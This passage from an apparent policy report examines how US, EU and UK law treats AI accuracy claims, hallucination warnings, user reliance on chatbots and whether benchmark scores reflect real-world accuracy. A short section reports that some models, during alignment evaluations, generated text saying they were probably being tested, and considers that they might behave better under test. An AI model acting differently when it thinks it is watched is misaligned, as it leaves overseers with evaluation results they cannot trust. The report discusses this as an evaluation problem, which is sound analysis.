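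An executive order issued the same month directed the FTC to issue a policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to AI models. The statement was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful output. That instruction does not reduce the evidence a seller needs for an accuracy claim.

The largest cases now come from the states. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

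These suits will probably test the law on claims without numbers more severely than DoNotPay did. "Safe" could mean that the company has installed safeguards, that harm is rare, or that a parent need not worry. Under Ferguson's approach, a seller whose claim is ambiguous needs evidence for each reasonable reading. A description of the safeguards is nearly enough for the first reading, but for the second the company would need a rate of harm, measured on long conversations with users of the relevant age that clinicians have graded. The states' evidence has a weakness too, because a list of terrible conversations does not show how common they are. But if parents took "safe" to mean that they need not worry, the states may not need a rate.

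### Who has to prove a claim in the EU and the UK

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers sales to consumers. Article 6 prohibits misleading information that is likely to affect a consumer's decision, even if it is factually correct. The article expressly covers information about the results to be expected from a product and the results of tests on it. Article 7 prohibits leaving out material information that the average consumer needs, and the Italian chatbot cases were mainly about such omissions.

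Under Article 12, courts and authorities must be able to require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, where appropriate in the circumstances, and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or insufficient. The authority does not have to run its own test of the chatbot. A separate directive on misleading advertising gives similar powers over claims made to businesses, such as claims about hospital software.

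The United Kingdom kept the substance of these rules after leaving the EU. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced its earlier regulations on unfair trading in April 2025. Courts can still require a trader to substantiate a factual claim and treat it as inaccurate if the trader fails. The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide for itself that a company broke the law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The British advertising industry's own code goes further and, like the American rule, requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them.

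The difference in timing matters to a company that advertised 90% accuracy without testing:

| | A later test gives 92% | The company produces no test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Violation, though the FTC may drop the case | Violation |
| EU | Probably no violation, since the claim was accurate | The authority may treat the claim as inaccurate |
| United Kingdom | Probably no violation of the Act, but a breach of the advertising code | The court may treat the claim as inaccurate |

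The American rule is better suited to AI. A product can change several times a year, so a test that a company runs after a complaint may measure a different version from the one it advertised.

### A benchmark score in an advertisement

Suppose a company advertises a health chatbot with the line "94% on a leading medical benchmark", and the model did score 94%. A buyer could rightly take this to mean that the model answered 94% of the benchmark's questions correctly. The buyer could also expect the chatbot to be right about 94% of their own questions about a rash or a prescription. The company has no evidence for that, because the benchmark consists of exam questions that supply all the relevant facts.

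The second reading counts if it is reasonable, because the FTC's policy on deception, which Ferguson cites, makes a seller liable when one of several reasonable meanings is false. Under its substantiation policy, the FTC also expects sellers to have evidence for claims they only imply. The FTC can use surveys to find out what buyers understand. If half of the people shown the advertisement expected right answers to 94% of their own questions, the company would have trouble arguing that this reading is unreasonable.

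Workado is close to a precedent, since its 98.3% figure was also a real result that the company applied to other material. But Workado did not tell customers that the figure came from research abstracts. A company that names its benchmark would have a better defence, because a sceptical reader can look it up. Advertising law has long dealt with false references to tests. Preston, in *Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions Resulting From References in Advertising*, treats misrepresenting cited proof as a separate category from lacking a reasonable basis. Any offence by the chatbot company would be lacking a reasonable basis, because its citation is accurate.

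If every published score implied accuracy in everyday use, companies would stop putting scores in advertisements, and buyers would lose one of the few figures that let them compare models. It would be more sensible to treat a score as a claim about everyday accuracy only when the advertisement connects it to a use. In a table for software developers, 94% beside the benchmark's name describes a test result, but the same figure next to a picture of a worried parent and the words "Ask about your child's symptoms" implies that the model is accurate about sick children. Small print saying that results may vary would not fix the second advertisement, because the headline would still give the wrong impression.

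European law reaches much the same result more directly, because Article 6 covers correct information that deceives by its presentation. The company could still be free to choose its benchmark. If it ran 20 benchmarks and advertised its best score, the advertisement would be true, but a reader might reasonably take that score as typical. The company should at least have the other 19 results and be able to show that the advertised one is not an outlier.

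### The incentive to claim nothing measurable

Sellers must substantiate objective claims, but they need no evidence for a boast that no test could confirm or refute, such as "the most helpful assistant you'll ever meet." A company that publishes a measured accuracy of 85% risks a dispute over its test, while a rival that has measured nothing and promises "answers you'll love" risks very little. Careful sellers may therefore decide not to publish their accuracy figures.

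The DoNotPay case limits this strategy. Vague words can still imply a standard of performance, especially if they name a profession, so a company that calls its product a "doctor" or an "analyst" needs evidence even if it never states a percentage. But a seller can avoid this requirement by choosing vaguer words.

A company that knows its chatbot gets a third of drug-interaction questions wrong, and sells it for answering them without saying so, is probably omitting material information under Article 7. American law also treats some omissions as deceptive. But a company that never tested its chatbot has no result to disclose, so a duty that depends on what a company knows can reward it for not testing. The AI Act avoids this problem for high-risk systems by requiring all providers to test them and state an accuracy figure, but a general chatbot that answers questions about medicines is not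 necessarily high-risk.

The FTC's six factors include the benefits of a truthful claim and the cost of evidence, so the agency could accept a limited test from a company that claims no more than the test shows. A claim such as "Right on 410 of 500 questions from our customers in September 2026, checked by two pharmacists" gives buyers the sample, the date and the judges. The FTC would have little reason to challenge it, and if the agency said so publicly, cautious lawyers would see less risk in publishing a figure.

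Large buyers such as hospitals do not have to wait for that, because they can make a supplier's error rate a condition of the contract and ask for the definitions that Texas required from Pieces. Someone choosing a chatbot on a phone can't negotiate such terms and will see only what the company decided to advertise.

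## Warnings that an answer may be wrong, and how readers use them

A law can require chatbots to display a notice that answers may be wrong, which warns consumers choosing a chatbot without making the company measure anything. Authorities have tried to get such warnings through consumer law, data protection law, government purchasing and a New York bill, with mixed success.

### The Italian chatbot cases

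The Italian Competition Authority treats the risk of hallucination as something consumers need to know about before choosing a service. It opened its case against DeepSeek in June 2025 and announced the closure in January 2026, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). Its April announcement added Mistral and NOVA AI.

According to Mondaq's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, DeepSeek promised to show a banner in Italian inside the conversation when someone asks about a sensitive subject such as law, medicine or finance, in addition to the permanent notice below the chat window. It will also translate its terms and conditions, which were available only in English. The Italian Competition Authority explains that NOVA AI agreed to make clear that it only gives access to several chatbots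 and does not combine or process their answers. Without that information, a customer might assume that the service compares the chatbots' answers and catches mistakes.

The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* describes the commitments as a concrete benchmark for adequate warnings, and reports that the companies had 120 days to comply or risk fines. The benchmark is weak because the authority never decided whether the companies had broken the law, so a rival that shows no warning can see what the authority will accept but still doesn't know what it could punish.

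A newer case may settle that. On 16 November 2026 Radiocor's *Antitrust* reported that the authority had opened a proceeding against Use AI, which sells access to models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini through one subscription. The authority objects to the company's information on hallucinations, as well as on trial offers, renewals and the right to cancel. It has 270 days to finish, so a decision should come by about August 2027.

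### False statements about real people

Data protection law requires more than warnings. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose of the processing. The rule covers only information about identifiable people, so it may apply if a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for a named person, but it does not apply if the chatbot gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol.

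The words about purpose gave OpenAI a possible defence. If ChatGPT exists to produce plausible text, and users know that, a false birthday is arguably not inaccurate for that purpose. A taskforce of European data protection authorities published its preliminary views in May 2024. According to William Fry's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB Regulatory Insights from Taskforce Report*, the taskforce accepted that the purpose of the processing was to train the model, not to provide accurate information, but expected that users would take the output as factually accurate. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes its conclusion that OpenAI's transparency measures help people avoid misreading the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". On this view, a company that warns its users has met its duty of transparency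 but must still meet its duty of accuracy. The taskforce did not set out what would be enough.

Two complaints by the Austrian privacy group noyb could force regulators to decide how strictly the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to chatbots. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his children and gone to prison. noyb wants the Norwegian regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model "to eliminate inaccurate results". No developer can eliminate them completely, so a strict reading of the principle would ban chatbots from discussing real people, while a lenient one would require only a warning. The principle calls for "every reasonable step", which allows for requirements between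 the two, such as making a model decline questions about the criminal records of people who are not public figures.

Both complaints are now with Ireland's regulator, because OpenAI has its European base there. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, reported in October 2026 that the Norwegian one was still in progress. Jansen also raises an earlier hurdle, that a hallucination may count as personal data only if it appears factual rather than fictional. A company could argue that a permanent warning makes everything on the screen look less factual. That argument would be weak in the Norwegian case, because the story contained the man's full name and details resembling his real life.

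Only one European authority has reached a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, and a court has since annulled it. Italy's data protection authority, a different body from the competition authority, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Chiara (2025) lists the accuracy principle among the breaches the authority found. The court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains that the judges considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, which was that the Italian authority lacked the power to act in a cross-border case. The court therefore did not decide whether a warning can satisfy the accuracy principle.

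### Federal purchasing and the New York veto

The United States government requires more than a warning from the language models it buys. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 allows federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles, ideological neutrality and truth-seeking. Truth-seeking includes a duty to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A permanent notice under the chat window would not meet that duty. If an official asks how many people died in a flood and the records conflict, the model's answer has to mention the discrepancy.

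*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The seller must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, resources for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. An agency may also ask how the model's instructions deal with incomplete or contradictory information, or request benchmark scores that compare ambiguous questions with straightforward ones. If the seller refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum does not cover national security systems and will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

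Lawfare objects that the standard is hard to enforce because language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. That claim about models goes too far, since a model can report that two sources disagree without knowing which is right. The concern about enforcement is stronger, because a model may mention the conflicting flood records in one conversation and omit them in the next, so one bad answer proves little. To show a breach, an agency would need to know how often the model acknowledges uncertainty across many questions with poor evidence. Vought's memorandum does not require sellers to measure that, although the optional benchmark scores come close.

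New York's legislature tried the simpler approach. Two of its members, Clyde Vanel and Kirsten Gonzalez, introduced a warning bill after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against them and several colleagues in 2024. The bill required every generative AI system to display a clear and conspicuous notice on its user interface that its output "may be inaccurate". According to JD Supra's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*, an earlier draft also required a warning that output may be "inappropriate". BillTrack50's *NY S00934* (2025) summarises the Senate version as requiring a notice "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" that output may be inaccurate, so a single message at registration would probably not have satisfied it. The duty fell on a system's owner, licensee or operator, so it could have applied to a shop running a chatbot built by another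 company.

The bill passed almost unanimously, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. Hochul objected that the bill would have covered artistic content that isn't meant to be factual, and might have conflicted with constitutional protection of free speech. Her objection has some force for a program that draws storyboards, but much less for a chatbot that answers questions about tenancy law. American courts also generally allow laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their services. Legislators could meet most of her objection by limiting the duty to products that companies offer for answering factual questions. Vanel hopes for a compromise in 2027.

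ChatGPT already shows a warning on screen that its answers may be wrong, while X's Grok has one only in its terms of service, according to Campbell. The bill would mainly have affected companies like X.

### What a warning does in court

OpenAI's warnings helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. ChatGPT produced a false summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that this was untrue and did not publish it.

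Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that in Georgia a statement is defamatory only if someone could have "reasonably understood [it] as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood ChatGPT's false summary of a lawsuit that way, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings, had seen ChatGPT make things up before, and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's data. When the court considered whether OpenAI had been at fault, it also treated the warnings, along with the company's work on reducing hallucinations, as evidence of care. Walters also lost because he had admitted that the summary caused no actual damage.

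Opinions differ on whether this is a good rule. AEI (2025) welcomes it because it gives companies a reason both to warn users and to reduce errors. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, calls the case so weak that little can be concluded from it, but notes that if warnings are enough to defeat such claims, bringing them will be pointless. The rule also gives companies a stronger reason to warn than to reduce errors, since adding a warning takes an afternoon and reducing errors takes years.

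The result depended heavily on the fact that Riehl did not believe the chatbot. Suppose an employer sees the same notice, asks the chatbot about a job applicant, and rejects the applicant after believing a false story of embezzlement. The applicant has suffered a real loss, and a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable for the employer to believe the chatbot despite the notice. That depends partly on how people respond to such notices.

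Customers' doubts about a chatbot's accuracy give a company less legal protection when the chatbot is describing the company's own business. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a passenger the wrong rule on bereavement fares. The right rule was on another page of the site, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known which page to trust.

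European product law gives warnings even less weight. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until then to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts consider warnings and instructions in judging this, but under the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers also cannot exclude their liability by contract.

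A manufacturer may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A chatbot company could hardly use this defence for hallucinations, because its own notice shows that it knew about them.

The directive compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and lost personal data, but not for a ruined reputation or a rejected job application. It also does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied that principle to an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker would argue that the advice was information, and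 the injured user would argue that the defect was in the software that generated it. Courts have not yet decided which argument is right.

### What readers make of a constant notice

Readers start out trusting AI answers too much. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) gave 301 people in the United States 40 exam questions each, along with a language model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When the answers came with the models' usual explanations, participants overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People who can look things up may do better, but the result casts doubt on the idea that a reasonable reader discounts what a chatbot produces.

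A notice that is the same under every answer can lower readers' trust, but it cannot help them tell good answers from bad ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a fixed disclaimer and two other measures with 400 people, using logic questions from a law school entrance exam and a task of estimating quantities in pictures. Participants answered alone, saw a language model's advice and answered again. Some saw the disclaimer with the advice, some saw highlighting on the words the model was least sure of, and others got advice that left out the final answer. People given these measures accepted wrong advice less often, but they generally did not get better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, because they also rejected more right advice, which offset some of the gain.

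Warnings also become less effective with repetition. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed phone users for three weeks and found that they heeded warnings about risky apps less and less, though the decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance. Those warnings appeared only occasionally, whereas a notice under a chat window is always visible.

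Vague warnings also don't help readers decide whether to check an answer. Suppose checking takes five minutes and an unnoticed mistake wastes an hour. If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, a user who skips the check loses 1.2 minutes on average, so checking isn't worthwhile. If it is wrong 15% of the time, the user loses nine minutes on average, so checking every answer saves time. A notice that output "may be inaccurate" is equally true of both chatbots.

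Even so, there is a decent case for requiring a warning. It costs almost nothing and needs no agreement on how to measure accuracy. New users can also learn from it that fluent text may be invented, which regular users already know. Italy's rule that companies must warn customers before purchase makes particular sense, because a customer at that point is judging the product as a whole and does not need to know which answers are wrong.

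Companies do not reliably keep warnings when the law does not require them. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that language models included a medical disclaimer in about 26% of their answers to health questions in 2022 and in about 1% in 2025. Those disclaimers were inside the answers, so they were harder to overlook than a line at the bottom of the screen.

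The main danger is that regulators and courts will treat the notice as enough. After *Walters*, a notice can do a lot to protect a company from liability even if it barely helps readers.

### Signals that vary with the answer

DeepSeek's extra banner is slightly more selective than the constant notice, but it depends on the subject of the question rather than the quality of the answer. A user who asks for Italy's standard VAT rate sees the same banner as one who asks about an obscure clause in a will.

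A signal that varies from answer to answer can save users a lot of checking. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 15 of them wrong, and a user has time to check 20. If every answer carries the same notice, the user has to choose more or less at random and will find three of the errors on average. If the chatbot marks its 20 most doubtful answers and ten of the errors are among them, the user can find ten by checking those.

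Experiments support the idea that these warnings help readers, though the wording matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the engine's answers included a first-person expression of doubt, such as the one in the paper's title, participants trusted the engine less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement appeared to come from less reliance on wrong answers, though participants still accepted some of them. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a similar but weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A legislator who prescribes the wording of a notice without testing it could therefore easily choose a less effective version.

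Spatharioti and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, used colour instead of words. Participants compared cars with the help of a language model, and tended to trust it even when its figures were wrong. When the researchers highlighted figures according to the model's confidence, participants spotted the wrong ones more often and made better choices. They could look up the highlighted figures, whereas participants in the exam experiment by Bo and colleagues had nothing to look up, which may explain why highlighting did little to improve judgement there.

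Citations can have a similar effect. In another experiment led by Kim (2025), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, with 308 participants, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

All this depends on how good the signal is. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people follow an overconfident program too often and an underconfident one not often enough, and have trouble noticing either problem. Participants who were given the information to notice it lost trust in the program and rejected its good suggestions too. A varying signal, unlike a constant notice, therefore needs evidence that it tracks the errors. That depends on whether a model can state how sure it is of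 an answer.

Marking some answers can also make people trust the unmarked ones more. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) showed news headlines to 5,271 people and put warnings on some of the false ones. Participants believed the marked headlines a little less, but they believed the unmarked false headlines more than people who saw no warnings at all. Chatbot users could easily make the same inference, though the study tested only headlines. In the example above, five of the 80 answers that the chatbot did not mark are wrong, and a user who takes the missing mark as a guarantee will accept all five. A company that adds a varying signal therefore still has reason to keep the constant notice, reworded to make clear that unmarked answers can be wrong too.

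## Whether a test score stands for accuracy in use

A declared accuracy, unlike a warning, needs a measurement behind it. For a general-purpose model, the available figures are mostly benchmark scores, which AI companies publish with each new release. A start-up that builds a CV sorter or a medication chatbot on such a model could save a lot of work by copying one of those scores into its own instructions. The main argument against doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

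1. A declared accuracy is a statement about a purpose and a population. It tells users how often the product will be right on the cases they bring to it.
2. A general-purpose model has no particular purpose and no particular population of cases.
3. The questions in a benchmark are not a sample of what people use the model for.
4. A benchmark score therefore cannot support a declared accuracy.

Better benchmark questions would solve the problem if the current ones were just badly chosen. But if a general-purpose model has no population of cases for the questions to represent, no set of questions can show how accurate it is in use.

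The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that a score on one set of questions is a poor guide to results on another. Examiners routinely assume the opposite about people. The route of a driving test isn't a random sample of the roads the learner will use later, but passing is still some evidence that the learner can drive on them.

### Whether a declared figure has to describe use

The AI Act links accuracy to a system's use, so the provider of a high-risk system cannot comply by reporting a result on test questions unrelated to that use. Consumer law is less strict, because "94% on this benchmark" is only a claim about a test unless the advertisement connects it to a use.

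A standard test can be useful even if it doesn't match how anyone uses the product. Carmakers in the EU have to state fuel consumption measured on a fixed laboratory driving cycle. Most drivers use more fuel than that, but the figure still helps buyers compare two cars because the gap is roughly similar across cars. Benchmark scores could work the same way if they overstated accuracy in use by a similar amount for every model and task.

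Benchmark scores seem to be a partial guide to accuracy in use. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Models that ranked high on knowledge benchmarks mostly ranked high on reasoning benchmarks too, and rankings often agreed as closely between the two groups of benchmarks as within each. A start-up choosing between two models can therefore learn something from almost any benchmark of this kind. But a ranking doesn't show how often a model will be wrong. The bank in the back-testing example ranked its borrowers correctly and still had 28% more defaults than it forecast.

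The result also raises doubts about construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. If scores for "reasoning" and "knowledge" rise and fall together, a company cannot use either one to show that its model is good at reasoning in particular. The clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or through poor reasoning. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

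The format of a test also matters. Benchmarks that shared a way of scoring answers, such as multiple choice, were more likely to rank models alike, and this effect was about twice as strong as the effect of testing the same concept. A company that declares 90% accuracy on a multiple-choice test may therefore be describing its model's skill at multiple choice rather than the ability the test is meant to measure.

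### How researchers choose benchmark questions

Most published benchmarks do not draw their questions from a sample of real use. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their questions, and 38.2% reused material from human exams or earlier benchmarks. About half of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

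Exam questions reused to test AI can mislead because examiners wrote them for people. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so its questions use easy numbers. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles the untidy figures in a company's accounts.

Random sampling also doesn't ensure that a test score reflects accuracy in use, because a random sample of licensing exam questions represents only questions of that kind. To represent a chatbot's use, the sample has to come from that use. The CV sorter's provider faces the same problem when it chooses representative data under the AI Act.

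When two of the review's coders read the same article, they agreed only moderately, and the companies that sell models today may use newer and better tests than those it covered. Another review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is weaker evidence of how common the flaws are, because its roughly 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 were all selected for dealing mainly with the limitations of benchmarking. It is still a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, and it found that researchers have repeatedly exposed weaknesses in well-regarded benchmarks, which is a reason not to trust a test just because it is famous.

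Some benchmarks closely resemble actual use. In one that Bean and colleagues describe, the model is given a database and a question in plain English, and must write the query that would retrieve the answer. A company selling a tool for that job could use such a test to estimate the tool's accuracy in use fairly well, especially if it replaced the test's databases with its customers'.

### Questions the model has already seen

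Even a well-chosen set of questions can become a poor test once it is public. Developers train language models on text, much of it from the internet, where benchmark questions often appear with their answers. A model may then reproduce an answer from its training data, a problem known as contamination.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 200 of them were in the training data. The model gets all 200 right and 70% of the other 800, for a total of 760. The developer reports 76%, although the model would score 70% on new questions of the same difficulty. An outsider usually cannot correct the figure, because the developer has not published the training data.

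The 38.2% of benchmarks that reuse old material are more likely to be contaminated, as Bean and colleagues point out. Testers can measure the effect by comparing scores on the old questions with scores on new ones that match them in style and difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while many leading models scored about the same on both.

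That result is weak evidence about current models, which have trained on more text that could include the newer problems too. The method is still sound, and a start-up can use it cheaply by writing its own medication questions and keeping them off the internet, which leaves little risk of contamination. Providers who quote a public benchmark lack that protection, and the older the benchmark, the less informative its score.

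### What gets lost between the model and the user

For a medical experiment, Oxford researchers wrote ten new scenarios so that no model could have seen them in training. The models did very well on these scenarios, but people who used them did badly.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in a scenario. Participants named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or to join a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

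| Test | Share in which a relevant condition came up |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario and answers | 94.9% |
| The model talks to a participant, and mentions a relevant condition at some point | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| The participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% |

Participants who used a model were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, but participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

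Information was lost in both directions between participants and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out some of the information the model needed. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The models suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

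The two usual substitutes for such an experiment, exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted this result. The researchers tested the same models on 236 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, covering the same illnesses. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also succeeded and failed on different scenarios than real people did.

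The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and its models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now far behind the best, so the 34.5% figure can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots. A newer model that asked better follow-up questions could recover much of what participants left out. Participants were also reading about an invented illness, whereas someone with a real headache can answer questions about it that a written scenario doesn't cover. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people who use them will do any better.

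Later tests do not necessarily settle whether a score stands for accuracy in use. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), AI agents and, for comparison, human doctors held live video consultations in 20 scenarios. These are much closer to real use than an exam is, but ten resident physicians played the patients, and doctors know which symptoms are worth mentioning. In the Oxford experiment, much of the loss in accuracy came from people who did not know this.

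The missing assumption in the argument is therefore right for at least one important use. The model's score when tested alone was a poor guide to the results people got when using it, and the gap was nothing like the steady difference between a car's fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road. If a provider declared 94.9% accuracy for a health chatbot based on such a test, the figure would describe how the model performs with a complete and well-written case history. The trial of the IDx-DR eye scanner avoided this mistake by having ordinary clinic staff take the photographs.

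### Whether models behave differently under test

Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it cheats when it has the chance. During these evaluations, some models have generated text saying that they were probably being tested. If a model behaved better in situations it classified as tests, the results would overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

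Accuracy tests are less exposed to this problem, because a chatbot that does not know the deadline for registering to vote in Michigan will not learn it by noticing that the question looks like a test. But it could search the web more often or reason for longer when it suspects a test, and the test would then overstate its accuracy in ordinary use. A multiple-choice question may also prompt the model to pick an answer, while a rambling message from a worried parent might have led it to ask a question first.

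A tester can look for such an effect by asking the same questions twice, once in exam style and once in the words of ordinary users, and comparing the error rates. If they differ, the rate for ordinary users' wording is the one to declare. For the CV sorter the risk seems small, because a job application looks much the same in a test as in a personnel office.

### Declaring accuracy for each task

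One reply to the argument is to publish a separate accuracy figure for each of several tasks, such as summarising the news or answering questions about voting, rather than one for the model. Each figure then measures accuracy for a particular purpose, which the model as a whole lacks. Several outside organisations have already tried this by putting questions to chatbots and having people check the answers. Their results show that it can work, but also that the figure depends a good deal on who does the checking.

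The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested how free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, the study covered 2,709 answers in 14 languages and involved 22 public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* explains that journalists from the broadcasters judged the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact.

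A company could declare three very different scores from the same answers. About 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details, so it could declare 80%. But 45% had a significant problem of some kind, often with sources, which would support only 55%, and 81% had at least some problem, which would support only 19%. Gemini had the highest rate of significant problems, at 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, according to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*. An accuracy figure alone would make Gemini look much better to a reader who only wants to know whether the facts are right. The broadcasters were judging how the assistants used their own reporting, so they may have been strict about attribution.

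These figures go out of date. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers in its earlier study and 37% in its part of the later study with the EBU.

Audits of election answers disagree even more. For *AI and Elections*, the States United Democracy Center collected 497 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI in autumn 2025 and another 402 early in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on many subjects to four chatbots. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven products in the months before the November 2026 elections. Its founder, Gardner (2026), summarises the results up to October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

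| Audit | Products | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Verifiable factual errors in 8.2% and 6.9% of answers |
| States United, early 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | No verifiable factual errors |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | At least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot | 13.9% of answers on how to vote wrong or outdated |

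These results could differ without anyone having made a mistake, because the groups asked different questions about different places and counted errors differently. States United Democracy Center found no false statements in ChatGPT's later answers, but ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90% of the center's questions about races for governor. A voter who relies on such a list may never hear of a candidate it leaves out, even though every name on it is right.

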